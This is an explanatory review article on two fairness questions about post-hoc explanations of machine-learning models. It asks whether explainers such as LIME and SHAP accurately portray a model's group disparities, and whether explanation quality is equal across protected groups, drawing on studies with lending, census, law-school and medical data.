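# Two fairness questions about explanations of AI models: accurate portrayal of the model and equal quality across groups

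## Models, explanations and the two questions

A machine-learning model is a computer program that derives its rule for making predictions from past examples. Banks use such models to assess loan applications, hospitals to estimate a patient's risk of dying, and courts to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Many of the most accurate models are too complex for a person to read, so computer scientists have developed separate methods, called explainers, that give a simplified account of why a model made a prediction or how it behaves in general. People use these accounts, among other things, to check whether a model treats men and women, or people of different races, alike.

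Explanations of AI models can fail people in two ways. An explanation can give a false picture of how fair the model is. The method that produces the explanations can also work better for some groups than for others, so that, for example, women get worse explanations than men. Papers often call both problems "fairness of explanations", although each needs its own measurement.

### Why explanations come after training

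A black-box model is one whose internal workings the user cannot read. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) write in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* that a model may be opaque because it has too many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or because its owner keeps it secret. The engineers of a large neural network can print out every parameter and still not see why it rejected a particular loan application. A scoring formula with six terms is just as opaque to the applicant if the bank will not publish it.

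Some models need no separate explanation. For example, anyone can follow the questions in a small decision tree to its prediction. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, call such models self-interpretable. Some researchers see a general trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, while the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that in many cases there is none. If an organisation uses a black box, the explanation has to be produced from outside the model after it is built, and is therefore called "post hoc". The explainer sends inputs to the finished model, records the outputs and uses both to build a simpler account of how the model behaves. It often needs no other access, so one tool can serve many kinds of model. Part of the demand for explanations comes from the law. Phillips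 and colleagues point to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which require organisations to provide information about the reasoning behind certain decisions.

The simpler account is often itself a model. Lundberg and Lee (2017) observe in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation, whereas a complex one needs a second, simpler model to explain it. The explainer trains this second model, called a surrogate, to imitate the black box, using the black box's outputs rather than real-world outcomes.

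A global surrogate approximates the black box for all inputs. A bank might publish a short decision tree that reproduces most of its model's decisions. A local surrogate approximates the black box only near one input, such as a single applicant's file, so each applicant gets a different one. The two kinds can disagree without either being wrong. Income may matter most across all applicants, for example, while a recent missed payment decides the outcome for one well-paid applicant. A regulator examining how a lender treats the public will usually want the global surrogate, but a rejected applicant will want the local one to learn what went wrong.

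### LIME and SHAP

Two local explainers, LIME and SHAP, recur throughout the research. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME takes one input and makes many altered copies of it, for example by removing some of its features at random. It runs each copy through the black box and records the prediction. It then gives more weight to copies closer to the original and fits a linear model to the weighted results, with a cap on the number of features. More generally, LIME chooses from a family of simple models the one with the lowest sum of weighted error in imitating the black box and a penalty for complexity.

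The user sees a short list of features with their weights. If a model diagnoses a patient with flu, the list might show sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no linear model that approximates it well.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the method of Lundberg and Lee, divides a prediction among the features. It starts from a base value, the prediction one would expect before learning anything about the applicant, and adds a contribution for each feature so that the total equals the model's output. Suppose the base value is a 50 percent chance of approval and one applicant's prediction is 65 percent. SHAP divides the 15-point difference between income and debts. Learning the income first raises the expected prediction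 from 50 to 70, and learning the debts then lowers it to 65. In the opposite order, the debts lower it from 50 to 40 and the income raises it to 65. Income adds 20 points in one order and 25 in the other, so SHAP assigns it the average, 22.5, and assigns the debts minus 7.5. The rule comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive division meets three conditions: the contributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature receives nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. The exact calculation uses every subset of features, more than a million for 20 features, so in practice software approximates it. The approximations often treat features as independent of one another, which is a strong assumption for pairs such as income and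 postcode.

### Fidelity

Fidelity is the degree to which an explanation matches what the black-box model does. For a black box $B$, a surrogate $E$ and $N$ people with data $x_1, \dots, x_N$, Balagopalan and colleagues define it as

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(B(x_i), E(x_i)\big)$$

where $L$ is a measure of performance. In the simplest case $L$ is 1 when the two models give the same answer and 0 when they differ, and fidelity is then the share of people on whom they agree.

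The fidelity formula does not include the true outcome. Suppose a bank's model predicts whether 100 borrowers will repay and is wrong about 30 of them. A surrogate that gives the same answer as the model for all 100, including the 30 mistakes, has a fidelity of 100 percent. A second surrogate that predicts repayment correctly for every borrower agrees with the model on only 70, so its fidelity is 70 percent. The second surrogate is a worse explanation of the model, even though it predicts repayment better. Phillips and colleagues make the same distinction between explanation accuracy and decision accuracy, and describe fidelity tests that use the system's own output as the ground truth.

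Fidelity also differs from plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches human judgement. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) distinguishes the two in hate-speech detection. Suppose a model flags a post only because the post names an ethnic group. An explanation that highlights an insult elsewhere in the post will look convincing to a moderator but misstate why the model flagged it.

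A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while relying on different inputs. For example, a surrogate that uses postcode may reproduce nearly all the decisions of a model that uses race, and a reader of the surrogate would not learn that race played a part.

### Protected groups and the fairness of the model

A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic on which anti-discrimination rules forbid unequal treatment. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) lists race, colour, religion, gender, disability and family status as examples. Deleting the characteristic from the data does not rule out unequal treatment, because a model can often infer the characteristic from other features. Researchers therefore judge a model by its results for each group, using several criteria.

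Demographic parity requires the same rate of favourable predictions in every group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and the model approves 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The demographic parity gap, the difference between the two rates, is 20 percentage points, so the model fails the criterion.

Equal opportunity compares the groups only on people who merit the favourable outcome, which in lending means those who would repay. Suppose 75 of the men and 50 of the women would repay, and the model approves 54 of those men and 36 of those women. The approval rate is 72 percent in both groups, so the model satisfies equal opportunity even though it fails demographic parity. If it approved only 27 of those women, their rate would drop to 54 percent and the model would fail equal opportunity too.

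Hardt and colleagues consider demographic parity seriously flawed. A lender could satisfy it by choosing reliable payers among the men and choosing women at random, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. Demographic parity would also rule out a perfect forecaster, which in the example would approve 75 men and 50 women. But it is easier to check than equal opportunity because it requires only the predictions and each person's group. Equal opportunity requires knowing who would have repaid, and a lender never finds this out about the people it turned away. That may be one reason studies of explanations use demographic parity so often. When a study calls a model fair, it means only that the model meets the criterion the study adopted.

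### The two questions

Relying on explanations where fairness is at stake raises two separate questions. The first is whether an explanation accurately portrays the model's fairness. The second is whether the explainer performs equally well on all groups.

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?*, approached the first question from the principle that explanations should neither raise false alarms about a fair model nor make an unfair model look harmless. For example, a consumer organisation might suspect a lender of turning down too many women. The lender withholds its model and customer records but provides a one-page decision tree that summarises how the model works. The organisation runs a set of sample applications through the tree, which approves 52 percent of the men and 49 percent of the women, and it drops the complaint.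 The model itself would have approved 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women on the same applications, so the tree was falsely reassuring. In a false alarm, the model treats the groups alike but the tree does not, and the lender may spend money repairing a fault that its model does not have.

With the model and suitable records, the organisation could have calculated the gap itself without using the tree. The 2021 paper acknowledges this, but argues that people who depend on explanations may not have the information needed for the calculation. They would then have to rely on the explanation for evidence of unfairness. An explanation has accurate portrayal if it shows the same degree of unfairness as the model. The technical literature calls this property fairness preservation.

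Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) took up the second question a year later in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*. They hold that explanations should not be less accurate for one gender, such as women, than for others. Suppose a doctor uses a diagnostic model that comes with accurate explanations for male patients and misleading ones for female patients. The doctor can see what the model relied on for a male patient and overrule it when the reasons make no medical sense. For a female patient, the doctor may accept a bad prediction because the false reasons look sound, or reject a good one because they look odd. MIT News' *In bias we trust?*, an article on the work of Balagopalan and colleagues, describes a similar risk in law-school admissions, where poorer explanations for female applicants could lead an admissions officer to reject more women than men by mistake. An explainer has equal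 explanation quality if it performs equally well for every group by a stated measure, such as fidelity.

Model fairness is a third property. It concerns the decisions people receive and does not depend on whether or how the model is explained. If a lender's model approves 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women, changing the explanation method from LIME to SHAP will not change the 20-point gap. Balagopalan and colleagues study how well explanations imitate a model for each group "regardless of blackbox model fairness", and Talukdar and colleagues call predictive fairness and explanation fairness "related but distinct objectives".

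Authors use the phrase "explanation fairness" to mean different things. Balagopalan and colleagues mean equal fidelity across groups, and Talukdar and colleagues mean equal plausibility. In their survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) mean that two people who are alike in everything relevant to the decision should receive the same explanation, whatever group they belong to. In their example, two loan applicants differ only in their group and both get the loan, but the explanations show debt counting more heavily against one of them. Popoola and Sheppard regard this as a fault in how the model reasons, even though its decisions satisfy demographic parity.

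## When an explanation portrays a model's fairness accurately

In 2021, Dai and colleagues proposed two criteria for checking whether an explanation shows as much unfairness as the model has. One compares how the model and the explanation treat groups, and the other looks at what happens when a single person's group is changed. An explanation of a very unfair model meets both criteria if it shows the unfairness in full.

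### The group criterion

The auditor runs the same people through the black-box model $B$ and the surrogate $E$, computes a fairness metric $M$ on each set of predictions, and compares the results. The explanation preserves group fairness if

$$|M(B) - M(E)| \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest mismatch the auditor will tolerate. For the lender in the previous section, the model's demographic parity gap was 20 percentage points and the published tree's gap was 3, a mismatch of 17 points.

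A surrogate gives false reassurance when its gap is smaller than the model's, and a false alarm when its gap is larger. The formula treats the two errors alike, so an auditor who worries more about missed discrimination than about needless investigations would have to set a stricter limit on false reassurance.

The sign of the gap also matters. If a model favours men by 10 points and its surrogate favours women by 10 points, the gaps are the same size but the explanation is badly wrong. Dai and colleagues subtract the groups' rates in a fixed order in their experiment, so this would count as a mismatch of 20 points. They do not recommend a value for $\varepsilon$, although their main example shows that the choice can decide the result.

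### A model with two thresholds

In the example, the model accepts people in group 0 if their score is above 6 and people in group 1 if their score is above 5. Dai and colleagues suggest that a rule like this might come from a correction for fairness during training. If scores in both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the model accepts 40 percent of group 0 and 50 percent of group 1.

Now suppose the surrogate uses a single threshold of 5.5 for everyone. It wrongly accepts people in group 0 who score between 5.5 and 6, and wrongly rejects people in group 1 who score between 5 and 5.5. Each error affects 5 percent of a group.

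| Rule | Accepts in group 0 | Accepts in group 1 | Gap | Agrees with model, group 0 | Agrees with model, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model (thresholds 6 and 5) | 40% | 50% | 10 points | – | – |
| Surrogate, threshold 5.5 | 45% | 45% | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| Surrogate, threshold 5.1 | 49% | 49% | 0 | 91% | 99% |

The surrogate at 5.5 agrees with the model on 95 percent of each group but hides the whole gap. With a tolerance of 10 points, it would even pass the group criterion.

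The last row shows the case where group 1 is the majority. Dai and colleagues made group 0 only 27 percent of the population and ran LIME, which learned a boundary much closer to 5 than to 6 because an explainer gains more agreement by fitting the larger group. With those group sizes, moving the threshold from 5.5 to 5.1 raises overall agreement from 95 to about 97 percent but lowers minority agreement from 95 to 91 percent. The surrogate's gap stays at zero throughout. All of this can happen without anyone manipulating the explanation, and an auditor who checked only overall fidelity would see an improvement.

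This happens because the surrogate leaves out group membership. A decision tree that split people by group and then applied the right threshold to each group would match the model on everyone. Dai and colleagues note that LIME's use of sparse linear models may be the problem, and that a shallow decision tree may do better.

With different scores, the same kind of surrogate shows a gap between the groups that the model does not have. Suppose group 0's scores run evenly from 0 to 10 and group 1's from 1 to 11, and the lender sets thresholds of 5 and 6 so that the model accepts half of each group. A surrogate with a single threshold of 5.5 accepts 45 percent of group 0 and 55 percent of group 1. It again agrees with the model on 95 percent of each group, but its acceptance rates differ by 10 points.

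### The counterfactual criterion

Let $x$ be an applicant's file and $x'$ the same file with only the group changed. Write $E_x$ for the explanation of the prediction on $x$. The explanation preserves counterfactual fairness if

$$E_x - E_{x'} \approx B(x) - B(x')$$

Changing the group should alter the explanation as much as it alters the model's output. In the two-threshold example, the model rejects an applicant with a score of 5.4 in group 0 but accepts the same applicant in group 1. The surrogate with a threshold of 5.5 rejects the applicant in both groups, so it fails this test. It fails for everyone who scores between 5 and 6, a tenth of the applicants, and passes for the rest.

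A surrogate is easy to test this way because both sides of the formula are predictions. With LIME or SHAP, the left side is the difference between two lists of feature weights and the right side is the difference between two numbers. Dai and colleagues leave open how to compare the two sides.

An explanation can also pass one criterion and fail the other. Suppose a lender's model uses postcode and ignores race. Changing the race on a file doesn't change the model's decision, so an explanation that also stays the same passes the counterfactual criterion. But if postcode and race are correlated, the model may still approve far fewer people of one race, and an explanation has to show that gap to pass the group criterion.

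### Local explanations and missing outcomes

The group criterion suits a global surrogate, but LIME fits a different surrogate for each applicant, so there is no single model to score. Dai and colleagues suggest computing the metric for each applicant in the dataset, using the altered copies of that applicant that the explainer generates. Balagopalan and colleagues instead record each surrogate's prediction for its own applicant and compare those predictions across groups.

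Both solutions have a weakness. The altered copies are artificial people, and if the explainer changes each feature independently, postcode and race are no longer linked among them. A gap computed on the copies then leaves out any discrimination that works through that link. Balagopalan and colleagues' method uses real people, but it tests each surrogate only at the point where the surrogate should fit best.

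SHAP poses a further problem. As Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a list of feature attributions does not by itself provide a way to predict an output. An auditor could add a person's SHAP contributions to the base value, but that total always equals the model's output, so the gap computed from the totals would match the model's gap whether or not the model is fair. The explanation would pass even if nobody reading the contributions could tell that the model discriminated.

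Most fairness metrics, including equal opportunity, also require the true outcomes, which artificial copies lack. Dai and colleagues conclude that they can check only demographic parity on the copies. An explanation could pass that check and still misrepresent whether the model treats creditworthy men and women alike.

### What the importance score of a protected attribute means

A quicker check is to see how much weight the protected attribute has in the explanation. In *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020) made this a formal test by treating demographic parity as equivalent to a negligible SHAP value for the protected attribute. They tried the test on COMPAS, a risk score for US defendants on which the news organisation ProPublica had published data. They did not have access to the original model, so they trained one to imitate it. Race had an average absolute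 SHAP value of 0.05 in this model, compared with 0.01 when they assigned race to defendants at random.

The result is good evidence that the imitation relied on race. But the supposed equivalence fails in both directions.

A score of zero does not establish parity. Dai and colleagues warn that the explainer may have assigned the attribute's influence to a correlated feature. In the earlier example, the lender's model uses postcode and ignores race. Interventional SHAP, the most common version, fills in the features it has not yet included with values drawn independently of the others. A feature the model never uses then scores exactly zero, so race scores zero no matter how much approval rates differ by race.

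Another version, called observational, fills in values typical of people who share the features already taken into account. Race can then receive credit for its correlation with postcode. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) proves by counterexample that a zero is inconclusive here too. In its example, a feature takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and the model's output depends only on that feature. The protected attribute is the feature's square, so there are two groups, 1 and 4. If the output is simply the feature's value, its average is zero in both groups. Knowing someone's group therefore does not change the expected output, and the protected attribute scores zero in either version of SHAP. But a lender that accepts everyone with an output above 1.5 would accept half of group 4 and nobody in group 1. The paper also proves that a zero does establish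 parity if the model is linear and the features are independent of one another. Data that include income, postcode and race will not usually meet the second condition.

The same pattern appears in real data. In *FairLint-DL*, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) trained a neural network on US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, compared with 0.891 for education. Yet the ratio of favourable predictions between racial groups was 0.564, where 1 would be parity. They suggest that race influenced the predictions through features correlated with it. The ratio is approximate because their tool reduces each attribute to two groups, while the data have five racial categories.

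A high score does not establish a disparity. Many methods for correcting a model openly use the protected attribute, and the lender with thresholds of 5 and 6 could equalise its acceptance rates only by looking at each applicant's group. An accurate explanation of the resulting model would give group membership some weight, and the test of Jain and colleagues would then classify the model as unfair. Dai and colleagues observe that an importance of zero might be more alarming for a model that is supposed to have been corrected in this way.

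A zero does not even guarantee that the model ignores the attribute. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a function that clearly depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every point where data occur. This is possible because SHAP also evaluates the model on combinations of features that never occur in the data, and the model's behaviour there can cancel out its behaviour on real cases. They propose shuffling each column of the data separately first, so that SHAP values are also computed for the unrealistic combinations. They proved that a feature with a value of zero on all of these combinations has no effect on the model. The lender that uses only postcode would still pass this stricter test, because its model does ignore race.

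Correlation also makes the ranking of features unstable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that if two correlated features are about equally important, retraining the model with a different random seed reverses their order about half the time. If postcode, which stands in for race, is correlated with income, one auditor may find that postcode matters more than income, while another, examining a second model trained on the same data, may find the opposite. In a credit example, 28 percent of the main reasons for rejection changed between retrained models at a correlation of 0.9, but none changed at correlations between 0.5 and 0.7. SHAP can rank features correctly for the model a lender uses today, but that ranking may not hold after the model is retrained. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 trained models and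 reporting features as tied when they cannot be separated.

Attributions are more useful for this purpose if the auditor considers all the features together. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026), a paper on medical images, derives an identity for a model whose output is a sum of feature contributions. Among patients with the same true diagnosis, the difference between a group's average output and the overall average equals the sum of the corresponding differences in each feature's average contribution. SHAP contributions also add up to the output, so the same arithmetic applies to a lender's model. If men's average score is 20 points higher than women's, the differences in the average contributions of income, postcode and every other feature must add up to 20, though gender itself may account for none of those points.

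### How well attributions reveal discrimination in practice

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested 16 variants of explanation methods on models that detect hate speech. They measured how much the model's confidence in its prediction changed when they replaced the words for one group with those for another, such as "Muslim" with "Christian". This is the change in output used in the counterfactual criterion. They then checked whether this change was larger for posts in which the explanation gave more weight to the group words.

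The best methods put more weight on group words when the model's prediction depended more on the group. One of these methods removes a word and records how much the prediction changes. Another uses the size of the model's gradient, which is its sensitivity to small changes in the word's numerical representation. Wang and colleagues used the gradient method to sort 4,000 predictions about race-related comments by the language model Qwen3-4B. Swapping the group changed the model's confidence by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the half with the most weight on group words and 0.09 points in the other half.

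The same explanations were poor at identifying the fairest of several models. Wang and colleagues ranked models by the average weight the explanations gave to group words, and compared this with a ranking by measured unfairness on new examples. No explanation method consistently did as well as swapping the groups on a separate set of posts and measuring the change. For the language models, this direct measurement produced exactly the right ranking. Wang and colleagues suspect that training or prompting a model to be less biased also changes how explanations distribute weight, so that weights from different models are not comparable. The explanations also often took more computation than the direct measurement. For group metrics such as differences in error rates, neither approach predicted the ranking better than chance.

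An attribution can therefore help a moderator find suspicious decisions by one model, but it is a poor way for a company to choose between two models. These results also concern words that name a group. A lender's postcode field doesn't name one, so an auditor would first have to know that it stands in for race.

Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, more directly score each feature by its effect on the model's fairness. One version compares the model's fairness before and after shuffling the feature's values among people, and the other compares the fairness of models trained with and without the feature. For the lender that uses only postcode, shuffling race would leave the approval gap unchanged, while shuffling postcode would close it, so postcode would get the high score. To compute these scores, an auditor needs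 the model and each person's group, which are enough to measure the gap itself. The scores are therefore useful mainly for finding out where a known gap comes from.

### A fairness penalty for LIME

Dai and colleagues also proposed a way to produce explanations that portray fairness more accurately. They add a third term to the sum of error and complexity that LIME minimises when it chooses a simple model $g$ from a family $G$:

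$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(B, g, \pi_x) + \lambda_1 \Omega(g) + \lambda_2 \psi(B, g)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the error in imitating the black box within the neighbourhood $\pi_x$ of the input, $\Omega$ is the complexity of $g$, and $\psi$ is the fairness mismatch. The weights on complexity and mismatch are $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. For demographic parity, $\psi$ is the absolute difference between the black box's prediction gap and that of $g$.

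They tried this on the COMPAS data with a three-layer neural network as the black box. They varied the number of altered copies that LIME generated, since more copies usually give a more reliable explanation, and plotted the average mismatch over all the defendants for ordinary LIME and for the modified version. They call the results promising but describe the method as "a provocation to start the conversation". That caution is warranted, because the trial covered one dataset, one model and one metric, and it measured success by the same quantity that the penalty is meant to reduce. They also did not report how much fidelity the explanations lost because of the penalty.

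In the two-threshold example, if scores are spread evenly in both groups, every surrogate with a single threshold accepts the same share of each group, so the mismatch is 10 points wherever the threshold lies. The penalty helps only if LIME may add group membership to the explanation and $\lambda_2$ is large enough to outweigh the complexity added by the extra feature. Even then, the surrogate might reproduce the gap through the wrong feature, such as postcode instead of race.

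### Testing a method and testing one explanation

A developer choosing between LIME and another explainer wants to know how well each preserves fairness in general, over many models and datasets. An auditor of a lender has a narrower question, which is whether one explanation, already delivered, is accurate. Dai and colleagues distinguish the two tasks and consider their criteria better suited to the first, because the calculations require a lot of information and access to the black box. An explainer with a good general record can still be wrong in the auditor's case. It might come within 2 points of the true gap for 19 models and miss by 10 on the twentieth, and there might be no sign of the error in that explanation.

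A single local explanation is especially weak evidence. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other cases, for a user who already knows the decision and the general kind of model. They proved that SHAP values are not informative if the model may be a decision tree of any depth, because any values a rejected applicant receives fit too many different trees to reveal anything about the decisions on other people. This holds for any finite number of explanations. SHAP values become informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow. A woman who receives an accurate explanation of her rejection therefore cannot infer from it how the lender treats women unless she knows that the model is simple.

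Popoola and Sheppard go further and argue that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair, because observed data cannot establish this without assumptions about what causes what. The group criterion requires only that two gaps match, which anyone who can run both the model and the surrogate on the same people can check. The consumer organisation with the one-page decision tree cannot do this because it has no access to the model. A regulator with that access could run the check and publish the mismatch alongside the tree.

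## When an explainer works equally well for every group

An auditor can test whether an explainer serves men and women equally well by choosing a measure of quality, computing it for each group and comparing the results. Two research teams published such audits in 2022, using different measures. SHAP showed no gap between groups in one audit but was among the most unequal explainers in the other. Later studies have extended the tests to language models and medical images.

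### Two fidelity gaps

Balagopalan and colleagues measure quality by fidelity, the agreement between a surrogate and the black box. Write $F$ for the fidelity over everyone in the test data and $F_j$ for the fidelity over group $j$ alone. Their first measure compares the worst-served group with the average:

$$\Delta_L = \max_j \,(F - F_j)$$

Here $L$ is, as before, the performance measure behind the fidelity score. The second measure takes the difference in fidelity between every pair of groups and averages over the pairs:

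$$\Delta_L^{\text{group}} = \frac{2}{G(G-1)} \sum_{k<j} |F_k - F_j|$$

where $G$ is the number of groups. Five racial groups form ten pairs. Men and women form only one, so the formula reduces to the plain difference between them.

The first measure matters to someone who knows only the overall fidelity and wants to know how much it could overstate the quality of explanations for one group. This measure depends on the sizes of the groups. In the two-threshold example of the previous section, the surrogate with a threshold of 5.1 agreed with the model on 91 percent of group 0 and 99 percent of group 1, a difference of 8 points. Group 0 was 27 percent of the population, so overall fidelity was 96.8 percent and group 0 was 5.8 points below it. If group 0 had been 73 percent of the population, overall fidelity would have been 93.2 percent and group 0 only 2.2 points below it. A badly served majority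 lowers the average, which makes its disadvantage look smaller. With two groups, the worse-served group's gap from the average equals the difference between the groups multiplied by the better-served group's share of the population.

Explanations can be equally bad for every group. A surrogate that matches the model on 60 percent of men and 60 percent of women has no fidelity gap, but it describes the model poorly for both. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore call an explainer fair only if its fidelity is equally high for all groups.

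### Four qualities of a list of features

Computing the fidelity gaps requires a surrogate that makes its own predictions, but many explainers return only a list of features with weights. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* compares the fidelity, stability, consistency and sparsity of such lists across groups.

It measures fidelity in two ways. The first works only for a model with known weights, such as a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Let $T_k(x)$ be the $k$ features that the explanation ranks highest for person $x$, and $T_k^*$ the $k$ features with the largest weights in the model. The score is the overlap between the two:

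$$\text{overlap}(x) = \frac{|T_k(x) \cap T_k^*|}{k}$$

Suppose a lender's model gives most weight to missed payments, income and debts, and the explanation for one applicant lists missed payments, income and postcode. The explanation includes two of the model's three main factors, so its score is two thirds. An auditor averages these scores separately for women and men and compares the averages.

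A neural network has no such list of weights, so the second way, the prediction gap, measures the model's behaviour instead. The auditor changes some of the applicant's features, chosen by their rank in the explanation, and records how far the model's output moves. If the ranking is right, changing the top features moves the output a lot and changing the others moves it very little. An explanation that ranks income first is suspect if changing everything except income lowers an applicant's chance of approval from 65 to 30 percent.

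Stability means that similar people get similar explanations. Two applicants whose incomes differ by ten dollars should not receive quite different reasons for a rejection. Consistency means that the same person gets the same explanation each time. LIME can fail here because it generates its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same person may produce different lists of features. Sparsity is the number of features whose weight exceeds a threshold. A long list is harder to read but may be more accurate, so a difference in sparsity between groups is harder to interpret than a difference in fidelity.

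An explainer can do well on some of these qualities and badly on others. An explainer that listed "income" as the reason for every applicant's result would be perfectly stable, consistent and sparse, but it would be wrong for everyone rejected for missed payments. An auditor who tests only one quality can therefore miss a gap between groups in another.

### Gaps for LIME, additive models and trees

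Balagopalan and colleagues used four datasets. In Adult, which is taken from census records, the models predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. In the law-school data they predict which students will pass the bar exam, and in MIMIC they predict which patients will die in intensive care. The fourth dataset concerns reoffending. The team compared men and women in Adult and MIMIC, five racial groups in the law-school data, and two racial groups in the reoffending data.

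For each dataset, the researchers trained two black-box models, a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer, on half of the records. They used another 40 percent to fit and tune the explainers and the last 10 percent as test data. They withheld the protected attribute from every model and ran each experiment five times. The explainers were LIME, SHAP and two global surrogates, a small decision tree and a generalised additive model. The additive model fits a separate curve for each feature and adds up their values, so a reader can inspect each curve on its own.

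The table gives the fidelity gaps for the neural networks in percentage points, where fidelity is the share of matching predictions. The first number in each cell is the mean difference between groups, and the second is how far the worst-served group fell below the average.

| Dataset | Groups | LIME | Additive model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 (sex) | 20.6 / 6.9 | 2.4 / 0.8 | 3.4 / 1.1 |
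| Law school | 5 (race) | 12.2 / 21.4 | 7.3 / 13.5 | 7.4 / 11.5 |
| MIMIC | 2 (sex) | 1.4 / 0.8 | 2.2 / 1.2 | 2.0 / 1.1 |
| Reoffending | 2 (race) | 2.4 / 0.9 | 0.6 / 0.2 | 2.3 / 0.9 |

The mean difference exceeded 5 points in only four of the 24 combinations of these three explainers, four datasets and two kinds of black box. Those four were LIME on Adult and all three explainers on the law-school data, all with a neural network as the black box. With a logistic regression, the mean difference never exceeded 4.5 points. The choice of explainer made a large difference on Adult, where the gap for the same neural network was 20.6 points with LIME and 2.4 with the additive model.

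LIME imitated the neural network's decisions about women much more closely than its decisions about men, which produced the 20.6-point gap. We can infer which sex was better served from the two figures for Adult. The worse-served sex's gap from the average is a third of the difference between the sexes, so the better-served sex made up a third of the data, and in Adult that is women.

Balagopalan and colleagues list the worst-served group for each of the 16 combinations of dataset, black-box model and global surrogate. It was the majority in seven, the smallest group in six, and one of the other racial groups in three. On the three datasets with only two groups, the majority and the minority were each the worst served six times. MIMIC was the only dataset on which the minority was always the worst served. An auditor who checked only the smallest group would have missed the worst-served group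 in ten of the 16 combinations.

There is reason to be cautious about the law-school figure of 21.4 points. The test data held about 2,000 students in five groups, so fidelity for the smaller groups was measured on few people, and the gap varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The figure also depends on how the team trained the black box. About 95 percent of the students passed the bar exam, and a model trained on such data predicts a pass for almost everyone. To avoid this, the team repeated the records of students who failed until both outcomes were equally common. When they trained the neural network without this step, LIME's mean difference between groups fell from 12.2 points to 2.9.

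The gap between groups also depends on how fidelity is measured. Whether two predictions match depends on a cut-off, here a score of 0.5. Balagopalan and colleagues also report AUROC, which has no cut-off. Here it is the probability that the surrogate gives a higher score to a random person whom the black box classified as positive than to a random person whom it classified as negative. On Adult, LIME's gap between the sexes was 20.6 points in matching predictions but only 3.0 in AUROC. This suggests that LIME ranked men almost as well as women but put more men on the wrong side of the cut-off. For the decision tree that explained the logistic regression on MIMIC, the gap was larger in AUROC (8.1 points) than in matching predictions (1.2). The paper's introduction gives the largest difference between groups as 7 percent, well below the largest figures in its tables.

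Balagopalan and colleagues describe most of the gaps as statistically significant, but this adds little information. They test whether a gap is greater than zero. The mean difference is an average of absolute values, so it cannot be negative, and five positive values in five runs are enough for a p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03. If they applied the test to the gaps as defined, almost any gap would have been significant. The size of a gap compared with its variation between runs is better evidence. By that standard, LIME's gap of 20.6 points on Adult, with a standard deviation of 2.0, is convincing, but the additive model's gap of 0.6 points on the reoffending data, with a standard deviation of 0.6, is not.

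### Gaps for feature attributions

*Fairness via Explanation Quality* instead counts how often groups differ, without focusing on the size of the differences. In the revised version of July 2022, Dai and colleagues compared six explainers on tabular data, again with logistic regressions and neural networks as the black boxes. They made 27 comparisons for each explainer, 162 in all, and each comparison combined a dataset, a black box and a quality.

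The groups differed significantly in 30 of the 162 comparisons, or 18.5 percent. Integrated Gradients had the highest rate at 33.3 percent, followed by SHAP at 29.6 percent. Integrated Gradients, which works on neural networks and other models with a gradient, moves in small steps from a neutral input to the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way. Integrated Gradients and SHAP together account for 17 of the 30 significant results, and the other four explainers account for 13 in 108 comparisons. The paper reports a p-value of 0.016 for SHAP's sparsity on a logistic regression trained on student performance but doesn't count it as significant. Including it would tie SHAP with Integrated Gradients at nine out of 27.

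Some tests would give significant results even if every explainer treated the groups alike. The usual 5 percent level suggests about eight in 162, but the expected number is lower because of how the tests work. For each comparison, Dai and colleagues ran the explainer five times and averaged the quality score for each group in each run, giving five averages per group. They then used the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all ten averages and measures how well the ranking separates the two groups.

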